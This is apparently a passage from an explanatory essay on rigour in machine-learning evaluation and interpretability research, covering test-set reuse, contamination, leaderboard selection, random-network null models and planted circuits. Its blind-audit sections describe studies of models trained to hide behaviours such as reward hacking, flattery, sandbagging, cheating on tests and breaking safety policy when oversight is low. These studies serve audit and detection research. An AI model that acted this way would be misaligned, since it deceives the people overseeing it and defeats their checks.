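In theory, reusing the test set could have inflated scores much more. An analyst who sees the accuracy of *k* classifiers on *n* test items can combine them into one whose score is inflated by roughly √(*k*/*n*). With ImageNet's 50,000 test images and 1,000 classifiers, this is about 14 percentage points. If the analyst had fixed all 1,000 classifiers in advance, the error would grow only as √((log *k*)/*n*), or about one point. (Both figures ignore constants.) In practice, researchers evidently ended up much closer to the second case.

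One reason may be that they built similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models made mistakes independently. If two models err on the same images, chance will raise or lower their test scores together, so trying both gives a researcher little more opportunity to overfit than trying one.

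Having more classes also reduces overfitting from test set reuse. With two classes, knowing that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, whereas with 1,000 it leaves 999 possibilities. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) turns this intuition into a bound. For 1,000 classes, 1,000 classifiers and 50,000 images, the bound allows accuracy to be inflated by about two percentage points instead of 14, again ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

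Researchers also usually keep a change if it beats the previous best and forget the rest, much as the Ladder would force them to. The analyst in the worst case, by contrast, may submit random guesses just to learn the test labels. Mania and colleagues cite work by Zrnic and Hardt that gives better guarantees for analysts who can't make unlimited use of answers from the distant past. Recht and colleagues found little in their own data to favour any one explanation, and several may be true at once.

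Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concludes more generally that a benchmark's rankings carry over to new data but its scores do not. PNASNet's score of 82.9% was specific to one set of photographs, but it beat AlexNet on the new photographs as well. Hardt also cites an even harder test, in which researchers retrained the main ImageNet designs from scratch on a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet in little except size. The designs finished in the same order.

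This is less reassuring for a mechanistic claim than for a new image classifier. The year-completion team claims that its four heads carry the start year, not that they are better than four others, and it offers a score of 88% as evidence. If the score falls to 60% on new sentences, the claim is in doubt even if those heads are still the best four in the network.

### Language models and leaked questions

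Unlike image classifiers, which learned from a training set that everyone could inspect, language models learn from scraped internet text that may include the test questions. This is called contamination, and it can inflate a score even if the developers never look at the test.

GSM8k is a public collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out how much models relied on having seen these problems, so they paid people to write a new version, GSM1k, without help from a language model. Each writer saw three old problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved every new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers differed. After this and later checks,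 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained.

The researchers also tested whether the new problems matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8k existed scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence because the models are so poor at arithmetic.

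Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to drop further, as one would expect if they had partly memorised them. But the strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so its old score had exaggerated a real ability.

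GSM1k itself is no longer useful as a new test set. The best model reached 96.6% on *Math*, a leaderboard from Scale AI, which built the test. Scale AI marked the leaderboard as deprecated in January 2025. The problems are now online in Scale AI's *gsm1k*, so a model trained today may have seen them.

Contamination can distort rankings as well as scores, because one developer's training text may happen to contain more of the test than another's. Hardt proposes correcting for this by giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them.

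GPT-2 small came out four years before the greater-than study, so it can't have learned that study's prompts from the paper, but newer models could have. A model trained on dozens of papers that quote the sentence about Mary and John going to the store might complete it from memory, and researchers would then be studying how the model recalls a famous example.

### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions, so at first it seems immune to these problems. A visitor types any question they like, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A model's score depends on how often it wins and against which opponents.

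*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models, and found that the problem had returned because a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

If the 27 versions were equally good and chance errors in their scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain from choosing among them is real, but an outsider who sees only one score can't tell how much.

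The companies with the most contests also collected the most data about what visitors ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard.

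LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed because this didn't address the paper's point. If a company uses the scores to choose which version to release, the published score is still the highest of many. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* announced a plan to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, which makes the competition fairer but doesn't make the winning score more accurate.

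Arena has since tightened its rules. Under a policy last updated on April 30, 2026, a company that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs. A company could still test 27 versions and release the one with the luckiest score. Only new votes on that version, counted separately from the old ones, would remove this advantage.

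The incentives have grown since then. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that every major AI company uses the leaderboard and that its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that third place in the mid-November ranking had 1,513 points and seventh had 1,503. A lucky gain of ten points would have brought seventh place level with third.

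Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. A team that tries 27 combinations of settings in a circuit search should likewise report all 27, then score the chosen circuit on prompts that were not used to choose it.

### Writing new prompts from the description

A claim about year completion involves a description of the behaviour and a list of sentences used to represent it, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) makes the same distinction for benchmarks, where "language translation" is the task and a file of English texts with German versions is one instance of it. A score on the file supports a claim about translation only if the file represents translation well, which requires a separate argument.

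Anyone who writes new test sentences with the old ones in view will tend to copy them. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues point out that programs that generate new test items mostly produce the same problem with different numbers, which covers a tiny part of the possible problems. The team should therefore give its custodian only the description, which can be the scope they agreed on for the holdout sets. The custodian should pass it to writers who have never seen "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

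One writer might produce "She was mayor from 1934 until 19" and another "The factory opened in 1952 and closed its doors in 19". If several writers ask what the description means, it is too vague, and the team should fix it before running any tests.

The custodian may also want the new sentences to be as natural as the old ones, and selecting for this could repeat the mistake in the rebuilt ImageNet test. If three people rate each sentence and the custodian keeps those with top marks, some will have scored well by chance, so a second group should rate the chosen sentences again. Matching on GPT-2's probability difference would avoid this noise, since the model computes the same value every time, but it would also exclude awkward sentences that the claim is supposed to cover.

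The team then changes one thing at a time, starting with the cheapest.

| What changes | What the team tests | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, with the old template | The same four heads | The team fitted its choice of heads to the original nouns and years |
| Template | The same four heads | The claim holds for a narrower range of sentences than the description, or the new sentences are harder |
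| Training seed | The best four heads that the same search finds in a retrained GPT-2 small | The mechanism may be peculiar to the original network |
| Model | The best heads that the same search finds in a different model | The mechanism may depend on GPT-2's design, vocabulary or training text |

If a team changes the template and the model together and the test fails, the team will not know which change caused the failure. The last two tests matter only if the team wants to make claims about language models in general.

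Suppose the heads retain 88% of performance on the original sentences, 84% on new sentences with the old template, and 66% on the new templates. The 4-point drop is close to what the team predicted, but the further 18-point drop needs an explanation. The first step is to check the full model on the new templates. If its probability difference has fallen below 50%, the test is inconclusive under the team's registered rule, because GPT-2 small is no longer clearly doing the task. If the full model does as well as before, it still has the behaviour, but the four heads no longer account for it.

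Two explanations remain. The new sentences may make every small set of heads look worse, or the team may have tuned its choice to the old template. Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by testing many early and late models. The team can do the same by testing the sets of heads it considered along the way. The figures below are invented.

| Set of heads | Old template | New templates, if they are harder | New templates, if the team overfitted |
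|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 70% | 49% | 65% |
| After dropping some nouns | 79% | 57% | 66% |
| Final choice | 88% | 66% | 66% |

If the new templates are simply harder, all three sets lose about the same amount and the final choice is still the best, but the team should lower its estimate of how much they explain. If the team overfitted, its later improvements disappear, and it should discard whatever reasoning led from the first attempt to the last. The comparison takes almost no effort to run, but it is possible only if the team has kept a record of its abandoned candidates.

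For the retrained network, the team repeats its whole search and ignores the heads' index numbers. Switching to a different model is more complicated because some newer models split 1973 into "197" and "3", so a sentence that stops at "19" is unnatural for them. The custodian would have to rewrite the prompts to suit the new vocabulary and confirm that the model prefers later years. Otherwise, the prompts could cause a failure.

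### Does interpretability have shared scores?

Image recognition had safeguards against overfitting that circuit research mostly lacks. Thousands of researchers used the same large tests and the same measure, so anyone could later compare all their models on a new test. A paper about circuits usually studies one network with its own prompts and its own measure, so its results can't be ranked against those of other papers.

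The similarity between models may not carry over to circuits either. If alternative circuits for a task differ as much as Mahale's did, each new attempt gives a researcher another chance to get a good result by luck.

Two benchmarks from 2025 supply some of what is missing. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods for finding mechanisms, on four tasks and five models. One part tests whether a method can find the circuit for a task such as indirect object identification, meaning the components and connections that matter most for it. The benchmark combines scores for circuits of several sizes, so researchers can't report only the size at which their method does best. The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition. Sparse autoencoder features did no better at this than plain neurons. The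 organisers keep some of the test data private and score submissions on it themselves.

Researchers are already designing methods to do well on this benchmark. The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on it in 2025, and entrants raised the circuit scores partly by combining existing methods. That isn't overfitting in itself, and the private data should expose a method that depends on particular sentences. But the private prompts belong to the same four tasks as the public ones, so a method could suit those tasks unusually well without the leaderboard showing it.

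SAEBench evaluated more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures and found that gains on the usual measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations with a given number of features, did not reliably improve results on more practical ones. The code and data are public, so developers can test a new design as often as they like, as they could with ImageNet. Eight measures make it harder to do well on everything by tuning for one, but they also let developers choose which results to emphasise.

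An outside group could rebuild either benchmark the way Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, by writing new tasks from the descriptions of the old ones and running every method on the leaderboard on them. If the scores fell but the methods kept the same ranking, a researcher could keep using the leaderboard to choose a method, but would still need to test any circuit it found separately on new prompts.

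## Trying the method on networks whose contents are known

Nobody knows for certain which parts of GPT-2 small complete a year, so a high faithfulness score can't prove that a method found the right ones. Researchers can also test the method on networks they have made themselves. They can measure how often it reports a mechanism in networks that lack it (its false-positive rate) and how often it finds a mechanism they have planted (its detection rate).

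To judge a claim, a reader needs to know how often the method confirms real mechanisms and how often it confirms false ones. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed mechanisms are real and the method confirms 80% of the real ones, or 24. If it also confirms 10% of the 70 false ones, or 7, a confirmed claim has a 77% chance of being true. If it confirms half of the false ones, the chance drops to 41%.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

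For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner measures a signal related to brain activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and a typical scan has 130,000 of them. They tested whether each voxel's signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods, using a threshold of p < 0.001. They found one cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

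At that threshold, about 130 of 130,000 voxels would pass by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, using two methods less strict than Bonferroni's, no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. The mistake was common. Of 260 brain-scan studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008, 67 did not report corrected results.

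Scanning a dead salmon can expose any fault that makes noise look like brain activity, including faults nobody has thought of, because a dead fish has no brain activity to find. But one fish shows only that false positives can happen. To find out how often they happen, researchers need to test many fish or, in interpretability, many networks.

### Comparing a network with randomised copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test in which the null models are copies of the network with random weights. A researcher who uses it goes through these steps:

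1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Run the whole method on the trained network and record the score.
3. Build *B* null models by drawing new random weights *B* times.
4. Run the whole method on each null model and record those scores.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (*B* + 1).

The formula treats the trained network as one of *B* + 1 networks. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1).

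With 20 null models, a trained network that beats them all has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, which just passes at the 5% level. If one null model matches it, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, and the claim fails. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and the claim passes with up to four matches (5/101, or 0.0495). The test is valid with either number, but it detects real differences more reliably with 100. A score that only 2% of random networks would reach passes 67% of the time with 20 null models and 95% of the time with 100.

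Testing many parts of a network separately takes more null models. With a Bonferroni correction, even a network that beats every null model needs at least 239 of them to pass when 12 layers are tested, and 2,879 when 144 heads are. Researchers can instead repeat the entire search on each null model, including the choice of the best head, and compare the best score from the trained network with the best from each random one. Twenty null models are then enough again. This also corrects for choices that nobody counted, as long as they are in the script. If the script computes three measures and keeps the most favourable, it does the same for every null model. Choices that the researchers made by hand, such as dropping awkward nouns, remain uncorrected.

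### What probes find in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, each with 100 null models.

The first probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, using BERT's activations averaged over each of 1,000 texts. At every layer, the probe was much more accurate than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones.

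Such a probe can work on a random network because the network still represents each word by its own set of numbers. The average over a review therefore partly records which words the review contains, and the probe itself can learn that words like "awful" usually appear in negative reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers, and a larger set of reviews might have made the difference clear.

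The second probe identified parts of speech in 500 sentences, and only BERT's middle layers stood out from the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the words and remains after they pass through random layers. If we compared the probe only with guessing, we would attribute all of that information to the network.

The third probe used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Gurnee and Tegmark had used the same data to study whether language models represent space. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings, the numbers a network looks up for each token before its first layer, and had random weights everywhere else. The probe's R², the share of variation in location it could predict, was about 0.45 from the embeddings alone. Random layers lowered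 it to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The probe did somewhat better with trained layers than with random ones, and in the last few layers the difference was far too large to be chance.

Pythia has learned some geography, since training sets the embeddings as well as the layers. But most of what the probe can read is already in the embeddings, which are a lookup table. Only the probe's performance above the null models supports the claim that the layers compute a map.

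### Choosing a null model

A network with random weights is one of several possible null models. Each keeps some things the same and destroys others, so each rules out a different explanation.

| Null model | What stays the same | What a high score on it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The network's structure and the input text | The finding doesn't depend on training |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The above, plus the embeddings | The information comes from the embeddings |
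| One block of layers random | The rest of the network | The finding doesn't depend on that block |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The probe can fit any labels |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The finding doesn't depend on individual neurons |
| Partly trained network | The structure and the early training | The finding appears before training is complete |

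A null model can be too easy to beat. The sentiment probe clearly beat guessing, so it would have passed a test with shuffled labels, and a paper that reported only that test would have looked convincing. A null model can also be useless for a particular claim. Rotating the activations mixes the neurons, but an ordinary linear probe trained on the rotated activations can learn weights rotated to match and get the same accuracy. Rotation is a better check on a claim about what one neuron means. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its neurons.

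The most useful null model keeps everything except what the claim is about. Researchers should choose it before they see the scores, as with any other decision about the analysis.

### Saliency maps of random networks

Researchers studying image classifiers used random weights as a check years earlier. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones, working from the last layer to the first, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising them.

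Maps made from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed as they should when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharper pictures, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier. Two other methods were misleading in a different way, because a bird was still recognisable in their maps after many layers had been randomised, even though they no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for the decision and which against it.

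Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of pictures was partly to blame. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a correct map and a map of a random network may look alike. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, a network classified pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check because it highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the random one. Plain gradients also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to show which of two methods is better.

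Both results can be right. Guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but its maps showed little of this on ordinary pictures of one centred object, so someone debugging a classifier with such pictures could still be misled. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map which doesn't depend on the model can't explain it. Their work shows that a method's false-positive rate depends on the task as well as the method.

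### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. A good score is supposed to mean that the feature has a clear meaning.

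Features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well in the largest model, but the random networks did worse in the smallest. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network new random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing. Researchers can therefore use the score to distinguish structure from noise, but the structure may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

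In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply defended sparse autoencoders by attributing the similar scores to features that respond to a single word. These features are the easiest to describe and test, and a random network has many of them. The thread also quotes a 2023 comparison in which Anthropic found many single-word features in a one-layer network with random weights, along with others that made little sense to a human reader.

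Heap and colleagues' own data support this defence. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. The problem is that a feature that activates on the word *file* can score as well as one that represents an abstract concept. Scoring only features that respond to many different words could make the comparison fairer.

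In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, every feature had to stay close to its random starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, this autoencoder did nearly as well as an ordinary one on several standard measures.

| Measure | Features kept near random directions | Ordinary autoencoder |
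|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Clarity of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the definition of "close" was fairly loose. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so up to 36% of a feature's squared length could point in a new direction. The features could therefore still learn a good deal, and the comparison mainly shows that learning beyond this limit barely changes the scores. Other researchers have started to build random comparisons into their scores. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* measures how similar the features are when autoencoders start from different seeds. With limited training, the similarity was within 1.5% of what random features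 would give, even though the reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

### Planting features and circuits

Random networks can't show whether a method would find a mechanism that exists. For that, researchers need to put one there.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct values for the total number of features and the number active at once, which nobody would know for a real network. When all features were equally common, a type called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three recovered almost none, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200. These three still reconstructed about 67% of the variation in the activations.

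With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three autoencoders recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variation. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the real features. These recovery rates may not apply to language models, whose activations may not be simple sums of separate features.

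Researchers can plant a circuit using Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. The program determines what each head and MLP does, so researchers know the correct circuit. But compiled weights look quite different from trained ones, and a method might find the circuit only because the compiled network is so tidy.

*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise with 85 networks that researchers trained to have the same internal structure as compiled ones. During training, they swapped activations in both the network and its compiled counterpart, and adjusted the trained network until the swaps had matching effects. They made one more network, with six layers of four heads each, in the same way from a proposed circuit for the indirect-object task.

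Suppose the planted circuit in such a network uses 6 of the 24 heads, and a method selects 8 heads, 5 of them correctly. Its detection rate is 5 out of 6, or 83%, and it wrongly selects 3 of the 18 heads outside the circuit, a false-positive rate of 17%. But 3 of the 8 selected heads are wrong, so 38% of the published circuit would be false. Readers couldn't learn this from the detection rate alone.

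### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. This showed that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. Three out of four is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%.

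Human auditors are also hard to reuse, because they can't forget the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained every version not to admit to its behaviour. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

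| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that the model completes as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped with only some versions. When the researchers taught the behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker of two methods to suppress confessions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they used the stronger method, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. A company that tested its tools only on the easier versions would have been too confident in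 them.

The agent sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. One of the models it investigated cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent features related to programming problems and their input formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the autoencoder's features raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. A detection rate measured this way depends on both the tool and the agent using it.

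All 56 versions had a planted behaviour, so these results provide little evidence about false positives. A simple test would run the same agent on the original Llama model and count how often its ten guesses match one of the 14 behaviours. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did include models without hidden abilities in a blind audit, and their auditors could not reliably tell them from the models with hidden abilities.

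A tool may also seem to uncover information that anyone could have got by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules, such as breaking a safety policy if oversight is low and logging is off. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions from each model, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

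When a model explained itself truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as using any tool. For the other models, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that gradients respond to the facts that decide the output, while the other tools mostly respond to whichever facts are in the prompt.

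### From planted behaviours to natural ones

A planted mechanism may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, whereas behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be more spread out. But planted behaviours can also be harder to find, because researchers often train the model to hide them.

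In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent search models' responses for anything unexpected and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. Such experiments give a known answer about what affects a natural behaviour, but not about the mechanism inside the model.

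The researchers then showed another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders. All three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, and Karvonen had led the work on one of them, but none improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for agents from three companies. It also held after an AI system had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

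The tools usually detected both the concept that an edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output explicitly described a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Similarly, in *Pando*, the tools that failed mostly reported what was in the prompt.

But Karvonen and colleagues' experiment differs from the earlier audits in two ways. The behaviours were natural, and the agents had to predict the effect of an edit instead of uncovering a secret. Either change could explain why the tools stopped helping. The agents also weren't allowed to intervene on the network, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The experiment therefore didn't test activation patching, which most circuit claims rely on.

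A better test would give the same edit-prediction task to models with planted behaviours, so that the only change was from natural behaviours to planted ones. If the tools helped with planted behaviours but not natural ones, success on the first would be a poor guide to success on the second. Until someone runs this test, failure on planted mechanisms is a good reason to doubt a method, especially if the planted case was simple, but success is only a reason to keep testing it.

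### Planted networks for the year-completion study

The invented team can't just copy the probe experiments. A random copy of GPT-2 small doesn't favor later years, so there is no performance for four heads to retain. The team could use a different score, such as the share of the change in the network's output that the best four heads carry when 1973 is replaced with 1901. But nothing would lead a random network to concentrate that change in a few heads, so the trained network would probably score much higher, which would show little more than that training matters.

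Networks with planted circuits would be more informative. The team could train 40 small transformers to complete years, using the approach from *InterpBench*. In 20 of them, four known heads would carry the start year. In the other 20, twenty heads would share that work. The team would then run its unchanged search on all 40 while someone else kept the list of which networks were in which group. If the search finds four heads and passes the 75% threshold on a network in the second group, the result is a false positive.

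Suppose the search finds the right four heads in 17 of the first 20 networks and wrongly reports a four-head mechanism in 1 of the second 20. The estimated detection and false-positive rates are then 85% and 5%, so a positive result should multiply the odds that four heads perform the task by 17. But with only 20 networks in each group, the detection rate could be as low as 62% and the false-positive rate as high as 25%, in which case a positive result would multiply the odds by only 2.5. Adding more planted networks would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show whether the rates hold for GPT-2 small, which learned to complete years from ordinary text.

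## When several mechanisms pass the same tests

Suppose the year-completion team's four heads meet the registered thresholds and work on the custodian's new templates, and the search that found them does well on planted networks. A different mechanism could still have produced these results. If both mechanisms predict the same outcome for every sentence, testing more sentences won't show which one the network uses.

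A question is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if enough of that evidence would rule out every answer but one. Which attention heads carry the start year may not be identifiable from faithfulness scores, even with unlimited prompts.

### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals the input, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

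There are four possible circuits: neither node, A only, B only, or both. To test a circuit, a researcher sets the nodes outside it to 0 and compares its output with the full network's. The researcher can also force a node to 0 or 1 in the full network and check whether the circuit predicts the result. A circuit that leaves out a node predicts that forcing it changes nothing. If the input is 1 half the time, each circuit gives the wrong output this often:

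| Circuit | Nothing forced | A forced to 0 | A forced to 1 | B forced to 0 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When no node is forced, three circuits are perfectly faithful: A alone, B alone, and both together. A researcher who prefers the smallest would discard the circuit with both nodes, which is the only complete description, and would still have no reason to choose A over B. Forcing one node at a time shows that both single-node circuits are incomplete. When the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the B-only circuit predicts 0. If the researcher forces B to 1 instead, the A-only circuit makes the same error.

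A researcher could register the prediction that A alone reproduces the output, test it on a million fresh inputs, and succeed every time. This would be no evidence for A over B, even though the success would not be due to luck or selective reporting. Ablation could also mislead a researcher who ablates only A, then only B, sees no change either time, and concludes that neither node matters.

Adding tests can only shrink the set of circuits that fit perfectly. In this network, the tests to add are obvious. In a large one, a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs, and finding the interventions that expose it is an open problem.

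### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations such as AND or OR, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

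They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Across the two algorithms, 159 placements passed every test.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

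Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network of the same size, one hidden neuron has three activation levels, depending on whether neither, one or both inputs are 1. The neuron computes "not both" if we count the middle level as "on", and "neither" if we count it as "off". Each reading can be part of a complete account of XOR, and Méloux and colleagues counted both because they checked readings only on ordinary runs.

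An interchange intervention could separate two of these accounts. The network would run on inputs 0 and 1, where the right answer is 1, but with this neuron's activation copied from a run on inputs 0 and 0. On the "not both" account, the neuron was already on, so the output stays 1. On the "neither" account, the neuron switches from off to on, and the output becomes 0. A single run would rule out at least one of them. Better tests would therefore leave fewer than 45,543 readings, but the 159 placements had already passed tests of this kind.

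### Mappings that fit any network

A network may spread one variable of an algorithm over many neurons. Researchers therefore often fit a mapping that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They usually allow only linear mappings, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, a researcher can map any network onto any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, such as that the network's layers keep different inputs distinct. In an experiment, flexible mappings achieved 100% accuracy on interchange interventions for the indirect-object task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The mapping can succeed because it is complicated enough to supply the structure that the network lacks.

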